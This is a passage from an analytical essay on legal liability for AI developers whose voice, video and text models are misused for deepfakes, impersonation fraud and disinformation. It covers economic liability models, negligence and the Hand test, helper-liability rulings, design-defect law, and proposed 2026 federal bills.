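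A safeguard at the same price that cuts harm by only 5% saves $25,000 and is not worth installing. The break-even point is 20%. Residual liability thus does most of its good by changing the design of the service, and it can do that only if a safeguard exists that works well enough. Otherwise the price rise is the only effect, and harmless subscribers bear most of it. (A flat levy on each subscription would raise the price too, but installing the filter would not reduce the bill.)

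Harmful subscribers can also go elsewhere, which makes the 60% harder to interpret. If most of the people the filter stops switch to a downloaded voice model, the filter still pays for itself by cutting the service's own bill by $300,000, but the public may be only slightly safer. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so x may barely affect π, and a developer that gives the model away has no price to raise.

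Hay and Spier also consider buyers who differ in wealth. If the manufacturer cannot tell who is solvent, the price a solvent buyer pays covers harm caused by insolvent buyers, and he is also liable for the harm he causes himself. Competing manufacturers respond by offering him a separate, safer product that insolvent buyers do not think worth the extra money. To avoid subsidizing throwaway accounts, a film studio might end up with a more restricted voice service than it needs. When most buyers are solvent, this distortion outweighs the benefit of manufacturer liability, so it is better to hold only buyers liable.

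### Finding and removing harmful accounts

A developer that hosts its own model can look for harmful customers and treat them differently. In *Holding Platforms Liable*, Hua and Spier (2025) study this possibility for a platform that connects businesses, some of them harmful, to the people they may hurt. They note that the analysis is the same if the victims are bystanders. For a hosted model, the platform is the developer, the businesses are its customers, and the victims are whoever the disinformation hurts.

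The developer can raise its price or pay for auditing, Hua and Spier's term for detecting and blocking harmful accounts. The more the developer spends on auditing, the larger the share of harmful accounts it catches, but each further gain costs more. How useful the price is depends on how much of the damage the account holders can pay for themselves.

Suppose, for example, that a harmful user gains $50 from the service and has a 60% chance of causing $100 of harm, while an ordinary user gains $40 and has a 10% chance of causing the same harm. Neither user can pay damages. Harmful users will also pay any price that ordinary users will pay, so the developer charges $40 and keeps both. If it isn't liable for the harm, it earns $40 from each harmful user and has no reason to look for them.

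Each harmful account causes $60 of expected harm and produces a $50 gain, so society loses $10 and it is worth spending up to $10 to remove the account. A developer that owes the full $60 but collects only $40 loses $20, so it will spend up to $20 on removal. If it owes $50 of the expected $60, it loses $10, the same as society, and spends the right amount. This is why Hua and Spier conclude that the best liability for a platform can be less than the full residual harm.

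The two sums differ by $10, the amount by which the harmful account holder's gain exceeds the price. Society's total includes this $10, but the developer's does not. It is far from clear that society's total should include it. Hay and Spier call the treatment of a criminal's gains debatable and set the matter aside. If the total leaves out a fraudster's $10, removing the account is worth $20 and full residual liability is correct. Leaving it out seems the better view when fraudsters use cloned voices to empty bank accounts, and the argument for a discount then largely disappears.

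The result also changes when account holders can pay part of the damage. The turning point in this example is $20 of each $100 of damage, where harmful and ordinary accounts value the service equally after allowing for what they may have to pay. If they can pay $30, the service is worth $32 to a harmful account and $37 to an ordinary one, so a price of $37 gets rid of the harmful accounts without any auditing. A developer with no liability of its own would still charge $32 and keep everyone if more than about 14% of its accounts were harmful. Making it liable for the rest of the damage removes that incentive.

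Checking who customers are can therefore do more than catch liars. For example, the contact and payment details that ElevenLabs requires make it more likely that a court can find a user and collect damages, which brings accounts closer to the point where price alone can deter the harmful ones. Hua and Spier add that a non-refundable application fee or a bond would also help, but a platform that is not liable has no reason to require either when account holders can pay very little.

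They find that the best level of liability is generally lower for shopping sites. Shoppers who expect dangerous goods pay less or stay away, so the site already has some reason to police its sellers. A person whose voice is cloned has no comparable choice, so developers are closer to the case where liability is most useful.

### What the models leave out

Neither paper puts a value on lawful speech. If a filter blocks a parody like Kohls's Harris video, the subscriber and the people who would have watched it lose something, while the developer loses at most one customer's fee. Hua and Spier do allow for such mistakes, and conclude that they are a reason for somewhat more liability. A platform dislikes losing paying customers, and in their model even ordinary businesses do some harm, so outsiders gain when the platform wrongly removes one. But outsiders often lose when a filter blocks satire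 or political argument. Nobody compensates the developer for the benefit to viewers, so a developer that has to pay for every harmful output has good reason to refuse borderline requests.

Hay and Spier also simplify by assuming perfect competition. They acknowledge that with fewer firms, liability would still change prices, but perhaps not for the better. A dominant developer may already charge more than its costs and serve too few people, in which case adding the average harm to the price turns away still more harmless users. Hua and Spier find that the best level of liability can be lower for competing platforms than for a monopoly, but in their model competition encourages auditing because potential victims choose between platforms, whereas the head teacher did not choose the video service.

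Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that supplies several competing deployers and negotiates a fee with each. The developer may invest too little in safety because it receives, through the fees, only part of the value its investment creates. A minimum safety standard raises investment, but a strict one can push the developer out of the market. Tsoy studies everyday errors such as unqualified advice, so the result only suggests what would happen with deliberate misuse.

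Hay and Spier also assume a single manufacturer, and they end by asking how far responsibility should extend. In 1995, Timothy McVeigh used fertilizer, diesel fuel and a rented truck to bomb a federal building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people. Hay and Spier ask whether the fertilizer manufacturer, the fuel company and the rental firm should all have paid. The same question arises on a smaller scale in the New Hampshire case, where a voice developer, a broadcasting company and a carrier each supplied something Kramer needed.

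The formal models' most serious omission for disinformation concerns d, the damage. They assume that every victim receives compensation and, in their basic versions, that going to court is free. If only a tenth of the harm in the voice service example led to a judgment, the 60% safeguard would save the developer $30,000, less than its $100,000 cost. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that when harms are diffuse or delayed, the share of the cost borne by companies that deploy AI falls toward zero, and so does their spending on verification.

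Awards can also be too high. Hay and Spier worry that overly sympathetic juries could discourage useful products. If nine-tenths of the harm never reaches a court, a court could in theory correct for the missing claims by multiplying each award by ten, but it would have to know that fraction. Nobody knows how many people believed the fabricated Iranian articles, or how much harm that did.

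## Liability for carelessness and for knowingly helping

Under a negligence rule, nobody has to estimate the total harm that a model's users do. A developer owes damages only to people hurt by its carelessness. If it took reasonable care, victims bear whatever losses the users cannot pay for. The head teacher would first have to persuade a judge that the developer of the video model owed her a duty of care. She would then have to name a precaution it skipped, and show that a reasonable developer would have taken it and that it would have prevented the clip.

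### Duty to a stranger

People generally owe reasonable care to strangers whom their conduct puts at foreseeable risk. *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928) is the classic American case on the limits of that duty. Railway guards pushed a man onto a moving train, he dropped a package of fireworks, and the explosion injured a woman further down the platform. New York's highest court rejected her claim because nothing about the package suggested a danger to someone standing that far away. The developer of a video generator could hardly make the same argument, because it can easily predict that some user will fake a real person doing something disgraceful, even though it cannot predict who that person will be.

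A careless defendant often isn't liable for harm done by a criminal, even if the harm was foreseeable. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns sued the manufacturers for careless marketing. New York's highest court held that the manufacturers owed the victims no duty of care, because the guns had passed through several sellers before reaching the killers and the court feared a limitless number of claims.

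New Hampshire's Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003). Liam Youens paid Docusearch, an online information broker, to find out where Amy Boyer worked. A subcontractor got the address by phoning her under a false pretext, and Youens drove there and shot her. The court held that a broker who sells information about someone must take reasonable care not to expose that person to a foreseeable risk of crime, such as stalking or identity theft.

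Docusearch dealt directly with the wrongdoer, whose order named the target. ElevenLabs was in much the same position when Carpenter used its software to copy Biden's voice. The developer of a downloadable voice model resembles Beretta, since it never deals with the user. Plaintiffs in Florida are now raising the question of duty in suits against chatbot companies. Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* lists among the core issues whether providers have a duty to identify likely misuse and users with bad motives. The Florida cases involve suicide and shootings, but a duty to look out for dangerous users would also help victims of fakes.

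The head teacher and the employer in the cloned-voice fraud face a bigger obstacle because they lost only money, which negligence law rarely compensates, though some courts make exceptions. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), New Jersey's Supreme Court let an airline sue for business it lost when a leaking rail car forced it to evacuate its terminal, because the railway could have identified the airline in advance as a likely victim. A voice developer's potential victims include anyone who has spoken in public, so most courts would probably refuse compensation unless a statute required it.

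### Whether the user's lie breaks the chain

A developer will also argue that the user's deliberate wrong caused the harm. Older courts often accepted that argument. The modern rule appears in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. If the defendant's conduct is careless because someone is likely to commit a particular wrong, that wrong does not excuse the defendant. A hotel that leaves its master keys on an unattended counter can't avoid liability by blaming the thief, since the risk of theft is the reason to lock keys away.

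This rule favors plaintiffs in voice-cloning cases. Consent checks are meant to stop people from copying voices that aren't theirs, so an impersonator does what the missing check was supposed to prevent. The developer still has a defense against more unusual consequences. For example, if a parent who saw the head teacher's clip burned down the school, the school's insurer would be unlikely to recover its losses from the developer.

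Past incidents make it harder for a company to claim that it could not have foreseen a harm. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the attorney Elimu Kajunju argues that only the first company whose AI agents broke into other people's systems could say it did not know this might happen. He was discussing a criminal hacking law that requires knowledge, which is harder to prove than foreseeability. On that reasoning, no voice-cloning company could say after January 2024 that fake recordings of politicians were unforeseeable.

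### The Hand test and a consent check

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge with no attendant aboard broke loose in New York harbor and sank. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is careless if B is less than P multiplied by L. Applied properly, the test compares the burden of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent, which is usually less than the whole expected loss.

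A hypothetical service makes 200,000 cloned voices a year. One in 2,000 goes to someone who uses it to defraud or defame a person, causing $8,000 of harm on average. The expected harm is therefore $4 per clone, or $800,000 a year. The service is considering a consent check that requires the person whose voice is being cloned to read a new sentence live. The check would cost $1 per clone, including computing, support staff and customers who give up. If it stops 40% of the harm, it saves $1.60 per clone, so reasonable care requires it. It would not be worthwhile if it prevented less than 25%.

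The service that installs the check spends $200,000 a year, and $480,000 of harm remains. Under negligence, victims bear that remaining harm whenever the users can't pay. Residual liability would charge it to the developer. If the service skips the check, it risks damages for the $320,000 of harm the check would have prevented, so a developer that expected every victim to sue and win would install the check.

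Individual victims may still lose. A plaintiff usually has to show that the missing precaution would more likely than not have protected her. If a check stops four in ten harmful voice clones, that average alone does not meet the standard. She needs evidence about her own case, such as a log showing that the impersonator uploaded a clip from a televised speech and had no way to produce a new sentence in that voice. A hosted service may have such a log. The law can therefore require a safeguard even when most of the people it would have protected could not win a claim.

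The burden B should also include the value of lawful uses that the check blocks. A consent check stops a family from restoring a dead father's voice, and it stops Kohls from parodying Harris. If one clone in 100 is a lawful copy of somebody who would never give consent, and each such copy is worth $70 to the people who make and hear it, the burden rises by $0.70 to $1.70 per clone, and the test no longer requires the check. This result depends on the $70 figure, and a parody has no market price on which to base it.

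A user who downloads the model could delete the check, so the check would prevent almost nothing and the Hand test would not require it. A plaintiff would have to argue that releasing the weights was itself careless. The burden of not releasing them is the value of every lawful use people would have made of the model, and a ruling that the release was careless would come close to banning it.

### What voice-cloning companies do

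In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, published an assessment of six voice-cloning services. Four of them, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, had no technical means of stopping a customer from cloning a voice without its owner's knowledge. They only required the customer to tick a box confirming a legal right to the voice, and the testers made clones from publicly available recordings on all four. Descript asked the speaker to record a statement of consent. Resemble AI required audio recorded on the spot for the first clone, but the testers got around that by playing a recording from a computer.

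The test covered only six companies at one moment, and ElevenLabs' 2026 election document now lists a comparison with a live reading. But the test's results bear on both sides of the Hand test. Two competitors already ran some kind of check, so the burden cannot have been prohibitive. The trick with the computer suggests that a weak check may prevent little, which a developer would cite as a reason to skip it. Requiring a new sentence for each reading makes the trick harder.

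### How much knowledge makes a helper liable

Secondary liability requires more than carelessness. In most American civil cases, the help must be knowing and substantial. *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983) shows how far this liability can extend. Linda Hamilton lived with a burglar, kept his accounts and typed the letters he used to sell stolen goods. He killed a homeowner during a burglary, and a federal appeals court held her liable for the death, although she had known nothing about that break-in. She had known the nature of the business and worked for it for several years.

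The U.S. Supreme Court applied *Halberstam* to technology companies in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman acting for the Islamic State had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an antiterrorism statute, arguing that the companies knew the group used their services to recruit and had done too little to remove it. The Court unanimously ruled for the companies. Liability required conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and a plaintiff with little evidence of knowledge needed more evidence of assistance, and vice versa. The Court reasoned that the companies had treated the group like any other customer, and that failing to remove it did not amount to helping with the attack. It left open that a supplier could be liable if its goods were so dangerous, or its way of selling them so unusual, that the sale itself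 counted as help.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico alleged that American gun manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers for the drug cartels. A federal statute bars most suits over the criminal use of guns, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had helped the dealers break the law. The Court again ruled unanimously for the defendants. A helper must take part in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about," a phrase from another of Learned Hand's opinions. Mexico's allegations showed at most that the manufacturers were indifferent and could have supervised their dealers more strictly.

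The most demanding of the three rulings is *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices about customers who pirated music. Cox cut off only a few dozen customers for piracy, and in 2019 a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court held that Cox was not liable for its customers' piracy, because a provider is liable only if it intends people to use its service for infringement. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it. Continuing to serve particular customers known to infringe is not enough. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to ruling out other routes to liability.

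*Cox* is a copyright decision, and the other two interpret federal statutes. A claim by the head teacher would fall under state law, and state courts can define helping more broadly. They often follow the Supreme Court's reasoning on such matters but don't have to.

### A general model and a tool for impersonation

The developer of a general-purpose chatbot should win easily under these cases. OpenAI knows that some of its users run influence operations, but Twitter had the same sort of general knowledge. When OpenAI found the Iranian operatives who were inventing reporters, it stopped them. If it had left them alone, a plaintiff would still have had to show more than inaction.

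The one real difference from Twitter is that ChatGPT wrote the Iranians' copy, while Twitter only carried what the Islamic State wrote. Under *Taamneh*, the more a company assists, the less knowledge a plaintiff should have to prove. But the model can answer a request before any employee sees it, and it is unclear whether a flag from an automated filter counts as the company's knowledge. If a court followed *Cox*, that question would not matter, because knowledge alone would not make the company liable.

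If a court counts a developer's knowledge toward liability for helping wrongdoers, developers have a reason not to investigate suspicious accounts. A company that investigates learns about particular wrongdoers, and if it then delays acting, that knowledge is evidence against it. Negligence law gives developers a reason to investigate, because they are liable for what they should have discovered.

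A website might offer a library of politicians' and executives' voices, copied without permission, and advertise "your boss's voice, live on any call." Because the advertising encourages fraud and the library has few lawful uses, the operator would probably be liable under any of the three rulings. It would probably also be judgment-proof. If it rents its voice model from a larger company, a victim who wants compensation would have to sue that company, which would be in the same position as the general-purpose developer unless it knew what its customer was selling.

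### Tennessee's law and the FTC's proposal

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security), in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice, including a simulation of it. It allows a direct claim against anyone who makes available a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorization. The website with the library of voices fits that description. A service like ElevenLabs would argue that its primary function is to make voices for authorized uses. A plaintiff might answer that a service that never checks for authorization cannot know this. The outcome would depend on how people actually use the service.

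The person whose voice was used can sue, as can a record company that has an exclusive contract with an artist. A winning plaintiff can recover actual losses and the defendant's profits. The Act therefore lets a singer or a head teacher recover for loss without injury, but it gives no claim to voters who heard a fake Biden or to an employer that paid a fake executive.

In February 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, proposed extending its new rule against impersonating government bodies and businesses to cover impersonating individuals. The proposal would also forbid supplying goods or services with "knowledge or reason to know" that customers will use them for such impersonation. A company has reason to know when the facts it has would alert a sensible person, so the standard lies between carelessness and actual knowledge. A developer that ignored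 repeated complaints about one account could break the rule without intending any fraud.

The FTC would enforce the proposed rule itself, through refunds to victims and civil penalties that can exceed $50,000 per violation. That would help an employer tricked into a wire transfer but do little about the robocalls, because the agency's authority covers deception in commerce and Kramer wasn't selling voters anything. The FTC took public comments on the rule until April 2024 and had not adopted it by the end of 2025.

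### The federal proposals of 2026

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Most of the bills that followed respond to break-ins by AI agents, incidents that companies had disclosed over the previous months, and none had become law by early December.

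Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which is strict liability. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as clarifying liability when developers' agents cause harm. Kramer's recording seems to fall outside that description, since people ordered, generated and sent it. An agent that a user instructs to write fake articles and pitch them to editors is harder to classify, because the agent causes the harm but does so on the user's instructions.

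The AI Agent Accountability Act, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, covers only hacking. It would amend the main federal hacking law, according to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both would face criminal and civil penalties.

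That bill would not cover disinformation cases, but its test for developers is ordinary negligence written into a statute, and a legislature could adapt it. Under a version for voice cloning, courts would consider whether the developer knew or should have known that its model could copy a voice from a short sample, and whether its safeguards were reasonable. Almost every voice-cloning company would meet the first condition, so only the safeguards would be in dispute.

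The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). A voice model that reads out a script as instructed has done nothing unintended, so the draft would almost always miss deliberate lies by users, although it could cover an agent that invented a false story while pursuing some other task.

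Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, is older and reaches much further into this subject. She released its nearly 300 pages in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) explains that developers would face claims for negligence as well as strict liability, and that the harms covered include financial loss, reputational injury and psychological anguish. That list would give the head teacher and the defrauded employer the kind of damage that negligence law often denies them. (The AI LEAD Act, a separate bill, would also apply product liability to AI systems.)

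The draft would treat a deployer as a developer if it substantially modifies a product or intentionally misuses it. If developer and deployer both contributed to a harm, the victim could collect full damages from either. The draft would also give everyone a federal property right in their voice and likeness, with damages of up to $750,000 for each work containing an unauthorized digital replica. It would leave in place state laws on "election-related" replicas.

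Even this draft lists only wrongs to identified people, so it would apply to a user's lie about a person but do little for deceived voters or for a public that trusts elections less. Its strict liability for reputational harm might also conflict with the Supreme Court's requirement of some fault in defamation cases. As of March 20, Blackburn had not formally introduced it.

Another bill targets deliberate lies but holds the user responsible. The AI Fraud Accountability Act, from Senators Lisa Blunt Rochester and Tim Sheehy, would make it an offense to use AI to impersonate a real or fictitious person to obtain money, according to WGMD's *Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act*. It would add little against users who already break fraud law and cannot be found.

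### Whether courts can judge reasonable care

Critics of negligence doubt that a judge or jury can decide what a careful AI developer would have done. Models and safeguards change within months, while a lawsuit takes years, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. A developer that cannot predict the verdict may overspend on precautions or withdraw a useful product. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, told senators that courts deciding one case at a time may respond slowly, and that existing law will not do enough to deter malicious misuse.

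Hindsight makes the difficulty worse. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood, and told others that the flood had already happened. About three quarters of the first group thought the risk too small to justify the expense. A majority of the second group, given the same information about the odds, thought the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. A jury that has heard how a scammer used a cloned voice to empty an old man's bank account will find it hard to keep in mind how rare such calls were when the developer chose its safeguards.

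Supporters answer that courts have dealt with new technology before. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that at a Senate hearing on September 30, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm called the common law "flexible and adaptable enough." But in the same testimony he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would mean courts would not have to decide what care was reasonable.

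Industry standards make carelessness easier to judge, because a jury can compare a company with its competitors or with a published framework. Some state bills protect companies that follow the risk-management framework of NIST, the federal standards agency, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*. But a common practice can still be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Learned Hand held the owners liable even though few tugs then carried radios, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. In 2025, four of the six services that Consumer Reports tested relied on a tick box. A jury could accept that as standard practice or decide that the whole industry had lagged behind.

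Expert evidence can fill some of the gap. Federal judges screen experts by asking, among other things, whether anyone can test their method and how often it errs. Tests of a consent check pass that screening easily, because an expert can upload a hundred recordings of strangers, count how many get through, and repeat the test on a competitor's service. A plaintiff can also use the pretrial exchange of documents to obtain failure rates that ElevenLabs and its competitors do not publish. That process is expensive, which favors the company over a plaintiff such as a head teacher who has just lost her salary.

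The objection is therefore weak for a consent check and much stronger for a filter on political scripts. An expert can measure how often the filter blocks a script like Kramer's and how often it blocks a comedian's, but can't determine how many blocked comedy scripts are acceptable to stop one fake robocall. Juries in New Hampshire and California may answer that question differently.

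## Strict liability and defective design

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whether or not its filter was reasonable, so a jury does not have to decide how many comedy scripts the filter can acceptably block. The victim does not have to identify a precaution the developer failed to take, and the developer decides for itself which precautions are worth the cost.

### How the two rules differ in theory

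If victims sue and win, both negligence and strict liability give a developer a reason to install any safeguard that is worth its cost. They differ over the harm the safeguard fails to prevent. In the voice-cloning example, that harm is $480,000 a year, or $2.40 per clone. Under negligence the service owes nothing for it, so the price of a clone rises by about $1, the cost of the consent check. Under strict liability the service also owes the $2.40, so the price rises by about $3.40. A customer who values a clone at $2 more than the old price would buy it under negligence but not under strict liability.

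Economists call this an effect on the level of activity. Negligence affects how carefully people do something risky, while strict liability also affects how much of it they do. As with residual liability, there is a gain only if the customers who leave are about as dangerous as the average customer.

Strict liability also encourages precautions that no plaintiff would think of. Suppose the developer knows from the service's records that most impersonators clone a voice within an hour of opening an account. Making new customers wait a day would stop many of them, but an outsider would not know to ask for it. A developer that is liable only for negligence could safely ignore the idea, but one that must pay damages for every fake has a reason to try it.

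*Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023) compares strict liability with negligence for a platform that can earn money from its users and from advertising or data. Both rules lead the platform to take efficient precautions. If it charges its users and the victims are bystanders, as the victims of disinformation usually are, more people use it under negligence than under strict liability. If extra users are so valuable to advertisers that the platform charges nothing, the number of users is the same under either rule, probably because the platform would rather pay damages out of its other income than lose users by charging them. Strict liability would therefore reduce the number of people using a paid voice service, but for a free chatbot funded by advertising it would mainly determine who bears the loss.

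Under either rule, the head teacher would still have to show which company's model made the clip. Strict liability gives the developer more reason to refuse borderline requests.

### How design-defect law brings back reasonable care

American product law is narrower than this pure form of strict liability, because the injured person has to prove a defect. A voice model that copies voices accurately works as its maker intended, so a victim of impersonation has to argue that the design itself is defective.

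Courts use two main tests for defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test suits a car whose brakes fail at low speed but helps little against an AI-made fake, because the user got what he expected and the victim never used the product. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court restricted the test to cases where jurors can judge from everyday experience what a design should withstand. For complicated products, jurors must use the risk-utility test, weighing the dangers of a design against the cost and drawbacks of a safer one.

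The risk-utility test is close to Learned Hand's formula for negligence. A voice service without the consent check has a defective design, because the check costs less than the harm it prevents. Once the service installs the check, the design is no longer defective, and victims bear the remaining $480,000 of harm, as they would under negligence. The price does not rise to cover that harm, so liability no longer reduces use of the service. The lawyer Sheila Birnbaum noticed this pattern in a 1980 article whose title traces the test from negligence to strict liability and back to negligence.

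The strict liability label still matters in some cases. The jury judges the product instead of the company's conduct, so a developer cannot defend a bad design by showing that it reviewed the design carefully. In California, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Shifting the burden of proof would help a plaintiff such as a head teacher who cannot afford an expert on video models.

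### Whether a model is a product

Strict liability for defective design applies only if the model is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* defines a product mainly as tangible property sold for use or consumption. Courts have also been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and ate mushrooms they had picked. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher, reasoning that product liability law covers the physical book and not the information in it.

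*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the best-known ruling on a generative model. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after long and intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company for design defects, among other claims. As *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* (2025) explains, the judge accepted that ideas and expressions are generally not products, but found that the alleged harm was possible only because of defects in the app's design, and let the claim proceed to that extent. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of the underlying model, a component of the app.

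Under this reasoning, the head teacher could not bring a complaint about what the clip depicts, but she could bring one because the service accepted a photograph of her from a stranger without any check. The distinction between design and content is harder to maintain for text. A filter on political scripts is a design feature, but a court can judge it only by looking at which words it lets through.

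The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which tests only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true. The parties settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. The case also concerned a chatbot that allegedly harmed its own user, with no impersonator involved. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, nevertheless places the decision in a wider trend, following rulings that examined social media apps feature by feature.

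OpenAI is contesting that trend in another Florida case. In October 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The judge does not have to follow *Garcia*, since one trial court's rulings do not bind another. Winning on the second argument would do little to help makers of voice or video models, because a fabricated clip is not factual information.

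The suits closest to the head teacher's case are over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which X users used to turn photographs of real women into sexualized images. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in January 2026, claiming defective design, negligence and unjust enrichment, among other wrongs (MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026)). A woman suing as Jane Doe brought similar claims in California on behalf of everyone Grok had depicted that way without consent (Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*). In September, a judge there refused to pause a proposed class action over such images or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). That procedural decision does not settle whether Grok is a product.

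State governments can avoid the question of whether an AI tool is a product by suing under consumer-protection law, as Virginia and Oregon did in November 2026. Both states allege that Musk's companies misled the public about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). A court that agreed with Oregon would still be judging Grok's design.

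A plaintiff who wins may still not collect damages. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. The company blamed legal and regulatory pressure as well as operational problems. Economic models that shift liability to the manufacturer usually assume that it can pay, but a start-up with a popular AI model and little revenue may be as judgment-proof as its users.

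### The argument of *Deepfake Liability*

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues argue that developers should be liable for sexual fakes, partly because victims often cannot recover from anyone else. Many people who make the fakes are teenagers who cannot pay or strangers who cannot be identified, and Section 230 protects the platforms that carry the images. The developer profits from the model and can change it. They also argue that the developer owes a duty to anyone its model will foreseeably hurt, much as a person who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is responsible when one child shoots another.

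Comparing a video model to a loaded gun in a playground is a good answer to a developer that blames the user, but it does not show that the model's design is defective, because film studios and teachers have good uses for a video model and nobody needs a loaded gun in a playground. The proposal therefore depends on identifying safeguards that are worth their cost. It calls an image or video tool defective if anyone can use it to make sexual fakes of real people instantly, anonymously and untraceably.

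A traceable-output requirement would make the developer embed a mark in fakes of real people that identifies the account behind them. After people used its AI video presenters for misinformation, Synthesia began adding watermarks that show where and how a video was made. It also keeps a record of every video. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues expect that being identifiable would deter many users even without a lawsuit. That is plausible for a boy who fakes pictures of a classmate, but much less so for a foreign operative with a throwaway account.

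Tracing also leads back to the person whose inability to pay was the reason for suing the developer. In New Hampshire, Kramer has been identified, and the voters still have no money from him. Determined users can also strip watermarks, which the proposal accepts because it aims only to make casual abuse harder. The harm to anonymous political speech is more serious. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would limit tracing to images and videos of real people so as not to discourage other creative work, but that category includes satire of politicians.

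To prevent sexual images of identifiable people, the developer could accept only text prompts for sexual content and refuse uploaded photographs. Sexual images of real people who have not consented have almost no lawful value, so this safeguard easily passes a risk-utility test. It would protect private people best, because a model's training data probably includes no photographs of the head teacher, whereas the model may have learned a film star's face and could reproduce it from her name. Extending the rule to all content would have stopped the head teacher's clip, but also Kohls's parody and any documentary that reconstructs a real event.

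If duties were stricter in riskier contexts, a developer would owe little care over a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair and a great deal over sexual images. This approach works when the output itself reveals the risk, as a sexual image does. But a clip of a woman hitting a child could be a scene from a crime drama or an attempt to ruin a teacher, and only the person who posts it knows which.

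**No liability for firms that comply.** Under this rule, a developer that has installed the safeguards owes nothing if a fake still hurts someone. That gives companies a clear target and less reason to refuse every doubtful request. But it turns strict liability into a standard of care, and the victim of a fake that gets past the safeguards must sue the user instead. The rule also gives a developer that has met the standard no reason to invent a better safeguard. Courts would have to write and update the standard case by case until legislators acted, and Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues acknowledge scholars' warnings that such lawsuits may produce poor rules.

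American product law rarely compensates emotional harm without physical injury. According to the proposal, courts restrict such claims to prevent unlimited numbers of plaintiffs, which is not a danger when the only plaintiff is the woman in the picture. The proposal's alternative is for her to seek the developer's profits instead of compensation for her losses, a remedy called disgorgement.

The amount repaid could be what the developer saved by skipping the safeguard, or all its profits from the unsafe product. The voice service saved $200,000 a year by leaving out its consent check. Taking back only that sum would leave it no worse off than if it had included the check, so skipping the check would still be profitable if there were any chance of escaping suit. Taking all its profits would deter it, but the sum would be unrelated to the harm and might close the service. It is also unclear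 how the roughly 100 people whom its users harm each year would share either sum. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues call the remedy extreme and note that courts usually reserve it for products such as drugs and sometimes guns. A group that gives its model weights away also has no profits to repay.

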